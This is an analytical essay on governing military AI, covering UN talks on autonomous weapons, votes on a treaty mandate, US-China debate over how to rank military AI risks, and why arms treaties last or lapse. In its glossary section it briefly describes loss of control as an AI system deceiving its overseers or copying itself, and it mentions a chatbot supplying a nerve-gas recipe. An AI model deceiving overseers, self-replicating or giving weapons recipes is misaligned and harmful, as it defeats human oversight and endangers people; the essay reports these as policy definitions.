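There is a serious case for not writing a treaty yet. Experts have not settled how to test a weapon after a software update, and a treaty written too early could put the wrong answer into law. Guidance is easier to correct but also easier to abandon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons now comes up for revision every year.

Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. In its view, autonomous weapons can reduce the harm war does, and each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. Russia accepts the Geneva group as a forum for discussion and says taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

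China said much less. It supports developing rules within the convention and wanted a next step that everyone could accept. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China's attitude is one of calculated ambiguity, since it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured" but does not say when that will be.

India called the September elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" but asked for more deliberation, not negotiation. It does not want rules that stigmatise new technology or hold back research, and it said that states "inhabit different security realities". Israel wanted the discussion to continue in Geneva and stressed that the report did not settle the legal nature of anything.

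Several governments hold positions between the two camps. Norway and Switzerland want to combine binding rules with non-binding guidelines. Singapore said that a treaty without the states that build autonomous weapons could hardly be effective.

If states cannot agree that a lawful weapon must behave predictably, they evidently read existing law differently, which is a reason to clarify it. Their disagreement is also a sign that they are not ready to write the clarification into a treaty. The argument for clarifying the law seems stronger the more autonomous weapons are already in use, because armed forces will settle these questions in practice if diplomats do not. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* mentions growing alarm about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

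### How many states want a treaty

Supporters of new rules win easily in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour, 5 against and 9 abstaining. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December.

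Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against an earlier Assembly resolution, which passed in December 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). That resolution led to a meeting in New York in May 2025, which 96 countries attended. The majority has hardly changed since then, but the United States and Israel have joined the opponents.

Fewer governments seem to offer support when they have to commit to more. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September that wanted to move to negotiations in Geneva, up from just over 70 in an August count by Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaigners. Seventy of the 76 belong to the convention, a majority of its 128 members. Voting for a General Assembly resolution commits a government to very little, so the 76 are probably a better guide than the 163 to which states would work for a treaty.

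### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November with a video message from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who had set the end of 2026 as his deadline for a treaty. Russia immediately objected to the agenda. It wanted the European Union and other observers to speak only in one session at the end of the week. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Moscow hoped to keep the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, suspended the opening session and later had to drop some formal meetings.

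Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the members negotiate a protocol. It would ban some kinds of autonomous weapon, restrict the development and use of others, and keep people responsible for the use of force. About 100 states supported binding rules, according to Reuters figures that Al Bayan cites, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

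Under consensus, a decision passes if no state formally objects, even if some dislike it. This gives an advantage to states that are satisfied with the status quo, since they get what they want if the talks fail. By the end of the week, the supporters had to choose between a weaker text and no agreement, and the Review Conference would not meet again for years.

Peru helped broker a compromise, which Thöni announced early on 21 November. He later said that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Associated Press report carried by WFTV gives the word as "elaborate" instead of "develop". The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend the instrument's legal form. Anews reports that a binding protocol is one possibility.

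Under the previous mandate, the experts had to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). They must now write the instrument itself. The timetable falls between the five years Washington wanted and the one year the ICRC and campaigners had asked for. The largest question, whether the instrument will be binding, is still open. The United States, Russia and Israel can block a binding protocol in 2028, as they blocked the proposal for one in 2026.

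Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome "a significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it "a watered-down mandate". Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that members had also sent the subject back to the experts at the previous Review Conference, in December 2021.

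Supporters have a better precedent in the convention's own history. In December 2002 its members told an expert group to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, the unexploded shells and bombs that armies leave behind, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. In September, Norway cited those talks as a model. But rules on autonomous weapons could limit what the most advanced armies can do in battle, while clearing up shells after a war takes no weapon away from anyone.

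### The UN's other track

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover a chatbot that misreads a ship's manifest, because no weapon chose a target. The General Assembly has begun separate discussions of military AI other than weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits on responsible military AI, also sponsored the first resolution on the subject, in December 2024. In it, the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, which he published with his own conclusions in 2025.

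In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the resolution arranged informal exchanges in Geneva on the secretary-general's report, proposals for new norms and next steps. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, but China did not.

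The Geneva exchanges in June 2026 were informal, so governments could compare views but not adopt anything. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe the discussions as a new forum for global governance of military AI. Small delegations will struggle to follow it alongside the weapons convention and the summits. By early December the Assembly did not seem to have set up any body to draft rules on military uses of AI other than weapons.

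On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly also passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, demanding that humans keep control and oversight of these systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against it, although each has promised in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This may be partly because the resolution covers whole systems, including the communications that connect them, while the promises cover only the final decision. Nuclear powers also seldom accept instructions from the Assembly on their arsenals.

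Governments that will not accept UN rules have still paid for UN research. In the summer of 2026 UNIDIR set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. Its head, Robin Geiss, said the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all contributed money, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). On 22 October the centre launched a forum on military AI for governments, companies, academics and campaigners. UNIDIR is also developing voluntary guidelines for industry and studying how armed groups might misuse AI.

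Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. A research institute cannot bind anyone, which is presumably why all five powers were comfortable funding it. It could still help with the less political questions that the Geneva experts left unfinished, such as how to test a weapon after an update. It might also let American and Russian specialists discuss such questions without their governments having to agree on a text.

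### Negotiating without the main producers

Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. In May 1996 the weapons convention's members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a full ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide, so no state had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, did not get it and stayed out. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

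Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after the convention's members failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006. Governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 signed it that December. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty. Brazil, which makes cluster munitions, also stayed out of the cluster treaty, but is now among the leaders of the campaign against autonomous weapons.

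The landmine treaty changed behaviour even among some states that never joined. The United States, for example, limited its use of anti-personnel mines to Korea for several years. Most producers stopped making these mines, legal trade in them nearly ended, and members destroyed more than 50 million stored mines. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,400 in 2013.

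The pressure was weakest on the states that felt most threatened. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine, the United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have since left the mine ban treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than anti-personnel mines. Many officers already doubted in the 1990s that mines were worth the trouble, while armies are now buying more autonomous weapons because they work when the enemy jams the radio link. Mines are also easy to recognise, whereas a photograph of a wrecked drone seldom shows whether a person or a program chose its target, so it would be hard to refute a government that denied breaking the norm.

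A treaty without the main producers could still do some good. It could ban companies in its member states from building or exporting the weapons and make it harder for armed groups to buy them. Allies that operate alongside the American military might press the United States to keep such weapons out of joint operations. But the treaty would do little about an accident between rival powers, because neither the American patrol boats nor the Chinese frigates in a disputed sea would have to obey it. Negotiating it outside the convention could also give the producers a reason to stop taking the convention's own talks seriously. South Africa wants negotiations as much as Austria does, but it warned in September against moving them out of the convention, and India and South Korea also warned against fragmentation.

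Panama has pointed to Article 8 of the convention as one way for supporters of negotiations to avoid the veto. It lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol, and the 70 members that favour negotiations would be enough. But the conference must agree on the protocol "with the full participation of all States represented", which governments have generally taken to mean consensus, so a single state could probably still block it.

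The other way is to take a blocked text to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Its supporters brought the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The Geneva experts could produce a draft that supporters might take to the Assembly after 2028. But the United States, Russia and Israel will help write that draft and can remove anything they dislike, so it may be too weak for the supporters to want it.

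## How could rivals agree on which military AI risks to address first?

The Geneva experts will work on only one kind of military AI, autonomous weapons, until 2028, while the new AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing could take up anything from stolen software to nuclear warning systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks rivals should first agree on how to choose which risks to address. In a November 2025 exchange that included Xiao, she argued that measures to govern military AI will be durable and effective only if they rest on a "mutually acceptable, analytical method" for deciding what to govern.

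Rivals could agree on a procedure for ranking risks by stated criteria. Each government could then see why one risk comes before another, and would have less reason to suspect that its rival had picked the topics to suit itself.

### A crisis in four phases

Sisson starts from a model of how an "AI-powered military crisis" unfolds between states. In the initiation phase, a system fails or a government uses one in a dangerous way, knowingly or not. In the action phase, an AI-enabled platform does something that other states can observe. The third phase is the effect, such as dead civilians, a damaged power grid, lost military equipment or a polluted coast. In the response phase, the harmed state tries to limit the damage, fights the military it holds responsible, or retaliates. If it responds with AI-enabled systems of its own, those can fail too and start the cycle again.

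She lists seven possible causes, three of them technical failures and four government uses. The illustrative examples in the table are not hers.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| **Technical failure:** an error that engineers can identify | A program trained on too few pictures takes a fishing boat for a missile boat |
| **Technical failure:** an error that they cannot identify, because the model is opaque or malicious | A model keeps advising a higher alert level and nobody can find out why |
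| **Technical failure:** a signal distorted by nature | A solar storm corrupts data from a warning satellite |
| **Government use:** intentional disruption | One state floods another's radar network with false data |
| **Government use:** intentional destruction | One state wrecks another's satellite with a missile or malicious code |
| **Government use:** accidental or unauthorised disruption | A program sent to spy on a network jams it |
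| **Government use:** accidental or unauthorised destruction | A drone outside its patrol area sinks a boat |

The other side sees only the action and the effect. If its radar network suddenly goes blank, the cause may be its own faulty software, a solar storm, an attack, or a spying program that did more than its owner wanted. Each would call for a different response. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who replied to Sisson in the same exchange, adds that even the action can be ambiguous, since many missiles and bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Sun therefore proposes that crisis channels include technical checks to help tell a malfunction from a hostile act.

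Governments can try to make a crisis less likely, for example by banning a certain use of military AI, or to make one less harmful. Sisson calls the first kind of measure "governance" and the second "preparedness."

The model does not fit the case of the Chinese ship very well. The chatbot made an identifiable error, but people, not an AI-enabled platform, acted on it. Sisson does count software that processes and analyses data as a military platform, so she could include the case by treating the interception as the action. But a ranking built on her categories could easily miss dangers that arise only when people act on an AI system's output.

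### Three ways to rank the dangers

The most familiar way to rank risks is to multiply the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths is as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000. Insurers can use this method because they have long records of fires and car crashes. But Sisson points out that nobody has a widely accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis, or even of a broad category of such crises.

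Another method is to count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system could cause a crisis. This requires no probabilities, but the counts will be incomplete because people cannot foresee every scenario. The counts also depend on how finely analysts divide the possibilities, since attacks on a water company, a power company and a railway can be treated as three scenarios or one.

The last method is to start with the systems expected to enter military use soonest. This requires predicting how quickly developers will make progress, and analysts have to keep revising those predictions.

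The following figures are invented, including the seriousness scores, which have no unit.

| Danger | Probability per year | Seriousness | Risk score | Foreseeable scenarios | Ready for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning error | 0.1% | 10,000 | **10** | 4 | In 6 years |
| Autonomous cyber disruption | 2% | 300 | 6 | **12** | In 2 years |
| Drone clash at sea | 20% | 20 | 4 | 7 | **Now** |

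Each method puts a different danger first. The nuclear warning error has the highest risk score, the cyber disruption has the most scenarios, and the drones are already at sea. A government that knew these results in advance could pick the method that produced the agenda it wanted.

Even if the two sides agreed on the method, they could still disagree about the numbers. If one side halves the probability of a nuclear warning error to 0.05%, that risk's score falls to 5 and cyber disruption moves to the top. If the same side also doubles the seriousness of a clash at sea, perhaps because the clash would happen near its coast, that score rises to 8. Its ranking is then the reverse of the other side's, although no estimate differs by more than a factor of two.

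Evidence would not settle such a dispute soon. The chance of sixty years without a nuclear warning error of this kind would be 94% if the true probability was 0.1% a year and 97% if it was 0.05%. Even a sixty-year record without such an error would therefore hardly favour either side, and military AI has no record that long.

Sisson also leaves open how much weight to give severity. States can rank dangers by harm to civilians, ignore that harm, or combine it with another factor. In the example, multiplying the number of scenarios by severity gives 40,000 for the nuclear error, 3,600 for cyber disruption and 140 for the clash at sea. This puts the nuclear error first, though it came last by a simple count. Any method that includes severity will tend to rank a danger first when it is far worse than the rest.

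Cyber disruption is the only one of the three dangers that no method ranks last. Two governments that could not agree on a method might still agree to start there, since each could begin with its second choice without giving up its own view of what matters. This is a sensible way around the disagreement, but a real list would be longer and might contain no such compromise. The result also depends on which dangers are on the list.

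A more basic problem is that the scores treat the dangers as separate. A clash at sea would put both militaries on alert, and an officer who expects an attack is more likely to believe a false warning of one. If one such clash in 200 led to a nuclear disaster with a seriousness of 10,000, the score for drone clashes would rise from 4 to 14, making it the highest of all. In Sisson's own model, a response can start the next crisis. A ranking of first causes alone would leave out this link, which may be why she speaks of ranking both "initiators and responses".

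### What Kahl, Sun and Xiao replied

Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon policy chief, thinks risk, volume and time are all worth discussing, but he doubts that ranking is the hardest part. Even if two governments agreed on what to address first, they would still have to find a measure that works, and outsiders cannot easily tell which platforms use AI. The governments may be able to do least about the danger they rank highest. None of Sisson's three methods accounts for this, whereas delegates at UNIDIR's 2024 workshop scored each idea for acceptability as well as impact.

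Kahl would therefore look for "no-regrets" steps, which are worth taking however the ranking turns out. One is a shared list of failures and incidents sorted by risk, volume and time, so that each entry carries all three kinds of information and nobody has to choose among them. He also wants the two countries to define Sisson's four kinds of government use together. Other steps on his list would cover all three dangers in the example:

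- a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications;
- a rule that a person must authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters;
- notice of exercises with drone swarms, followed by a report on the safety lessons;
- a promise not to fake or manipulate official messages with AI, with agreed ways to verify a text or a voice.

This approach suits a short list of measures that require little from governments. But they will regret the smallest changes least, so the approach could leave the worst dangers unaddressed for years.

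Sun finds fault with each of Sisson's methods. Ranking risks by probability is attractive in principle, but there is too little data on real failures of military AI to calculate the probabilities, and existing ratings rest largely on experts' subjective judgement. Simulated scenarios are more feasible but incomplete. Nearness to deployment is the most practical criterion, though it can miss an immature technology that suddenly comes into use. Sun suggests a hybrid, in which governments deal first with systems near deployment and keep watching the others.

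In the example, this would put drone clashes first and cyber disruption next, with nuclear warning errors on the watch list. A watch list seems inadequate for a risk as serious as nuclear war. To address this, Sun proposes adding red lines, categories of military AI that the United States, China and other major powers would agree are strictly off limits. Red lines don't require estimating probabilities, since both sides only have to agree that the outcome is intolerable.

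However, a red line cannot rule out malfunctions. Governments could promise never to let AI launch nuclear weapons, but they cannot promise that a warning system will never be wrong. They could ban AI from warning systems altogether, but in a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. Sun says the two countries should instead break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risks at each step, and look for red lines that both can accept. For example, they might let AI sort satellite images but require an officer to check any alert before it is sent.

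In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University gives another reason to look at steps. Qi writes that AI is embedded at many points in the complex systems through which people and machines make strategic decisions, so governments must manage those systems and not just a few AI tools. If that is right, any ranking would have to split "nuclear warning error" into ten or twenty entries, each with its own probability, and rivals would find it even harder to agree on the estimates.

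Sun's larger reservation is that even the best ranking will not bring stability without trust between governments, restraint in the arms race and eventually international law. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, went further in November 2025 and called rebuilding basic mutual trust "the only viable path forward". Xiao thinks the two countries are caught in a security dilemma and that the lack of an agreed method is one sign of it. Yet Xiao recommends discussing Sisson's ranking, because a technical discussion might reduce misunderstanding. On this view, the ranking is useful mainly for building trust.

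Governments would seldom agree on weapons if they had to trust each other first. Xiao (2026) puts less emphasis on trust in a later article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asking only for "a minimum level of mutual confidence" and arguing that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. David Edelman, an American member of the Track II dialogue, similarly says in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), recorded at a UN conference, that the dialogue has rested on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

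Xiao's article also proposes an order, using three categories from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts: misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions, and risks to society as a whole. Xiao thinks misuse offers the best chance of early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that risks to society, such as harm to children or lost jobs, may be the least politically sensitive. This approach ranks subjects by how easily governments can agree on them, which is probably closer to how diplomats choose. But it would leave accidents between armed forces until later, even though Xiao cautions that a false warning could look like a hostile act.

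Sisson accepted in her closing comment that the model does not fully cover technical detail or politics. She said that most discussion of military AI is either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to guide them, and that she had simplified on purpose to make people discuss concepts and values instead of trading stories about events. She wanted the model to be useful "when the time is right", not to prove or predict anything. This is more modest than her opening claim. A model can help organise a conversation even if measures could last without it.

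She conceded from the start that there is no basis for thinking one ranking method will prevent crises better than another, and said that governments must not use this uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. But if measures must rest on an agreed method, and nobody can show which method is best, a government that wants delay can use the argument over methods as its excuse.

Another Tsinghua researcher, Dong (2025), had already questioned the idea of a common ranking. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong argues that defining the risks of AI has become a contest between states. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models puts Silicon Valley at the centre, as both the source of danger and the partner needed to control it. European talk of ethics and trustworthy AI extends Europe's experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety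 "a global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Dong concludes that a unified framework for governing AI risk is "neither achievable nor necessary", and that states should try different approaches and learn from one another.

Dong is writing about AI in general, where people disagree even about what counts as harm. The objection is weaker for an accidental collision at sea, which both navies would regard as bad. But it still applies to the choice of how to rank risks. Ranking them by how close the technology is to deployment would put American patrol drones near the top. China might welcome scrutiny of American patrols or refuse to discuss rules that make them safer, but either way it would consider the consequences before accepting the criterion.

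### Agreeing on what to count

Two governments that want to compare risk rankings need to know that they are ranking the same things. The parallel glossaries from Brookings and Tsinghua show how much work this takes. The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and they reached a joint interpretation of 25, according to *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), a report from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In February 2025 they exchanged 20 more risk-related terms, and each side then defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

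The definition of a risk affects its ranking, and the American and Chinese definitions of "loss of control" differ. In the Brookings glossary (2024), the American experts use the term for situations in which people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese definition in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) begins similarly but also includes loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, because terrorists might obtain that knowledge with the help of AI.

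A terrorist who gets a recipe for nerve gas from an obedient chatbot is an example of loss of control in the Chinese glossary, but would normally count as misuse in American terms. If each team listed scenarios under "loss of control", the Chinese list would be longer even if both teams had imagined the same events. Ranking risks by counting scenarios would then place loss of control higher for the Chinese team than for the American team, and both sides might miss the reason.

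The two glossaries also differ on "meaningful human control". The American experts require operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, to know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and to have a tested weapon and proper training. In CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts note that the phrase is not an official military term. They understand it to mean that people confirm critical steps, including the target and the moment before a strike. The air defence battery left on automatic overnight would seem to fail the Chinese test, but under the American entry its commander could argue that switching it on was an informed decision. The Chinese experts' reading is stricter than their government's list of features that make an autonomous weapon unacceptable, which the same glossary reproduces.

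Rivals also need a common scale for seriousness. The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as one that could permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. By population alone, the threshold is nearly 70 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China, so the same number of victims could count as a catastrophe in one country but not in the other. A limited war over a reef would not meet the definition in either country. A scale for military accidents would need more steps at the lower end, where most incidents that start crises would fall.

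The experts have begun to move from defining terms to ranking risks. The agenda for their February 2026 meeting in Munich included the meaning of "loss of control" and "AI risk stratification", or sorting risks into levels (CISS, 2026). They do not seem to have published a joint ranking since.

Chinese and European experts took a different approach, described in CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). In four meetings during 2024 and 2025, they sorted the risks into broad categories, worked through scenarios and then discussed confidence-building measures. The scenarios included a decision-support system that misidentifies a civilian ship and the use of AI-enabled weapons in a land conflict. The experts concluded that governments should start with core technical problems such as bias and unreliable systems. They chose this starting point without a formula, but they also had less at stake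 because Chinese and European forces seldom confront each other.

### What official documents have in common

Researchers can also look for shared priorities in what governments and companies have already written. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. The researchers marked 430 passages and judged how far the two countries agreed on each of eight kinds of risk. Agreement was strong on unreliable systems and a lack of openness toward users. It was moderate on five other risks, including weak cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak only on privacy.

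They also compared ways of governing AI, with less encouraging results. "Risk assessments" were among the methods with weak overlap. The term covers identifying possible sources of harm and sometimes quantifying them, which is roughly what Sisson wants the two governments to do together. The two countries seem to share many concerns but lack a common way to assess them.

Rivals can worry about the same risk for different reasons. American documents treat AI help with chemical and biological weapons as a national security threat and focus on how much AI adds to what a person could do without it. A Chinese test of AI models placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", near gambling and pornography. Both countries might list chemical weapons as a shared risk but design quite different tests for it.

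The study provides little evidence about military AI because its documents are mostly civilian policies, technical standards and company papers. Siddiqui and colleagues collected them in April 2024, and the American side relies heavily on an executive order by President Biden that his successor has since revoked. They warn that the areas where countries agree are not necessarily those where dialogue would be most valuable. Two governments may agree about a danger because neither has to give anything up to deal with it.

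*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes major powers as converging on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Siddiqui and colleagues had found little concern in Chinese documents about AI's power to persuade, so either Chinese views on manipulation have changed or the agreement is weaker than the commentary suggests. None of the four is an accident between two armed forces, although the commentary mentions AI that probes nuclear command systems. Governments find it easiest to name dangers that come from terrorists, criminals or the machines themselves, whereas an agreement about patrol boats would require each to admit that its own forces are part of the problem.

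### Does a measure need an agreed method to last?

Sisson offers no historical cases to support her claim, and the best-known measures count against it. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 without ranking the possible causes of nuclear war, and they kept it for decades. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear decisions also came about without an agreed method, though it is too recent to show much about whether it will last. Brookings says its dialogue with Tsinghua helped prepare the ground on that subject, but those talks had produced glossaries, not a ranking of risks.

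A defender of Sisson could answer that the Cuban missile crisis took the place of a method because it showed both governments what to fix first. That is a fair point, but it changes the claim from rivals needing a method to rivals needing a shared priority. They can get one from a frightening crisis or from separate calculations that happen to agree. The 2024 statement seems to have come from separate calculations.

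Rivals also didn't have to rank the risks before agreeing on the hotline, because it helps with what Sisson calls the response to a crisis. Leaders can use it whether the crisis began with a software error, a solar storm or a rogue officer. A rule for testing nuclear warning software addresses only one cause and does nothing about patrol boats. Governments that begin with measures for the response phase can therefore put off much of the argument about causes.

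An agreed method would matter more for a broad agenda, where time is short and each item burdens the two sides unequally. Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at Brookings, called the official talks of 2024 "shambolic" in the podcast with Edelman, because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. But diplomats could have fixed that by agreeing on a list beforehand, without an analytical method.

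The current dialogue has the same problem on a larger scale. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists hacking, biological weapons, runaway AI agents, military use and mass surveillance as possible subjects. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports the topics Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped to cover, but doesn't mention a way to rank them.

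Xiao noted in September that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda and that many of the proposed items therefore came from the United States. If the talks follow an American list, Chinese officials can later drop any item as an American concern. Items that both sides chose using agreed criteria would be harder to disown. If a new danger appeared or a new government took office, officials could also use the agreed method to redo the ranking without reopening the whole negotiation. A method would therefore probably make a broad agenda last longer, but no rival powers seem to have tried one for military AI.

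Waiting for a method could delay action for years, because the experts took almost five years from their first meeting to publish their first glossaries. In the meantime, the two governments could adopt an incident form or a rule for patrol boats while the Track II teams applied the glossary approach to rankings. Each team would independently score the same ten dangers by all three of Sisson's methods, then publish its figures. If both teams put the same danger near the top, officials could start with it. The largest differences between the figures would show them which estimates to debate.

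## Which instruments last, and why?

Recent experience suggests that legal force does not guarantee that an agreement will last, though diplomats usually seek it when they want an agreement to outlast the leaders who made it. Between August 2019 and February 2026, the United States and Russia withdrew from, or let lapse, four treaties that limited their forces or opened them to inspection, and five European states left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which limits no weapon, is older than all five treaties and still exists.

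### Treaties that ended or lost members

| Treaty | In force from | What happened | Exit clause | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: no land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988 | The US left on 2 August 2019 | Article XV, six months' notice | Russia had deployed a forbidden missile |
| Treaty on Open Skies: unarmed observation flights over members' territory | 2002 | The US left on 22 November 2020, Russia on 18 December 2021 | Article XV, six months' notice | US: Russia restricted flights. Russia: the American exit upset the balance |
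| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE): caps on tanks, artillery and aircraft | 1992 | Russia left on 7 November 2023 and the US suspended the treaty a month later | Article XIX, 150 days' notice | NATO had expanded and had not ratified an updated text |
| New START: caps on long-range nuclear weapons | 2011 | Expired on 5 February 2026 | None used: ten-year term, already extended once by five years | US: the treaty left out China and Russia's shorter-range weapons |
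| Mine Ban Treaty | 1999 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland and Poland in early 2026 | Article 20, six months' notice, no exit during a war | The threat from Russia since it invaded Ukraine |

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over a missile's range that visual inspection could not settle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019), Washington concluded in 2014 that a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, flew further than the treaty allowed. Moscow first denied that the missile existed, then denied having tested it to a forbidden range. In January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to put it on display. The Americans refused because inspectors cannot confirm a missile's range by looking at it, and insisted that Russia destroy it. President Trump also objected that China could build such missiles freely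 because it had never joined the treaty.

Governments mostly followed the exit clauses, but some had stopped complying long before they left. Russia stopped applying the CFE Treaty in 2007 and quit its consultative group in 2015, as Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) reports. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, saying he could not let American inspectors into nuclear sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Neither treaty has a clause on suspension.

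Ukraine tried to suspend the mine ban treaty in July 2025. A state at war cannot leave that treaty, and Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the other members also rejected the suspension. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), Ukraine has since acquired, made and used new mines, including some delivered by drones. The treaty makes it clear that Ukraine is in breach, but it has not stopped Ukraine from using mines.

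Legal force did slow withdrawal. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the mine ban in May 2025, the government gave notice in June, and the exit took effect on 27 December, according to Brussels Signal (2025). The American limits on mines were only a policy, and Hegseth reversed them on 2 December with one memo. Treaties also made states destroy weapons. Members of the CFE Treaty got rid of more than 72,000 pieces of equipment, by the count in Arms Control Today's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*. Finland destroyed over a million stored mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Finland*, and leaving the treaty, which takes six months, would not restore them.

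Voluntary restraint has done no better than the treaties it replaced. After the INF Treaty ended, Russia said it would not be the first to deploy intermediate-range missiles, but it dropped that moratorium in August 2025, complaining that NATO had never matched it (The Moscow Times, *Russia Ends Voluntary Ban on Intermediate-Range Missile Deployments*, 2025). Since New START expired, its limits have depended on a similar promise. Russia's foreign minister said Moscow will respect them "only as long as the United States does not exceed the above limits" (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Inspectors no longer check compliance, and talks on a successor treaty had not begun by late September, when a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

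### Why states choose weaker promises

States often prefer an agreement without legal force, and Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, gives four reasons. Such an agreement lets governments avoid a formal and visible pledge, skip the political trouble of ratification, settle matters quickly and quietly, and change or drop the agreement later. A treaty makes a promise more credible because the state openly stakes its reputation on it. But states also use informal agreements for serious matters, and Lipson notes that one ended the Cuban missile crisis.

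A promise to observe an unratified treaty can hold for years. The US Senate never approved SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range weapons. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it, but in March 1981 his State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union did not. Reagan repeated this in June 1985, while accusing Moscow of violations. The United States exceeded the limits in late 1986, about a year after the treaty would have expired.

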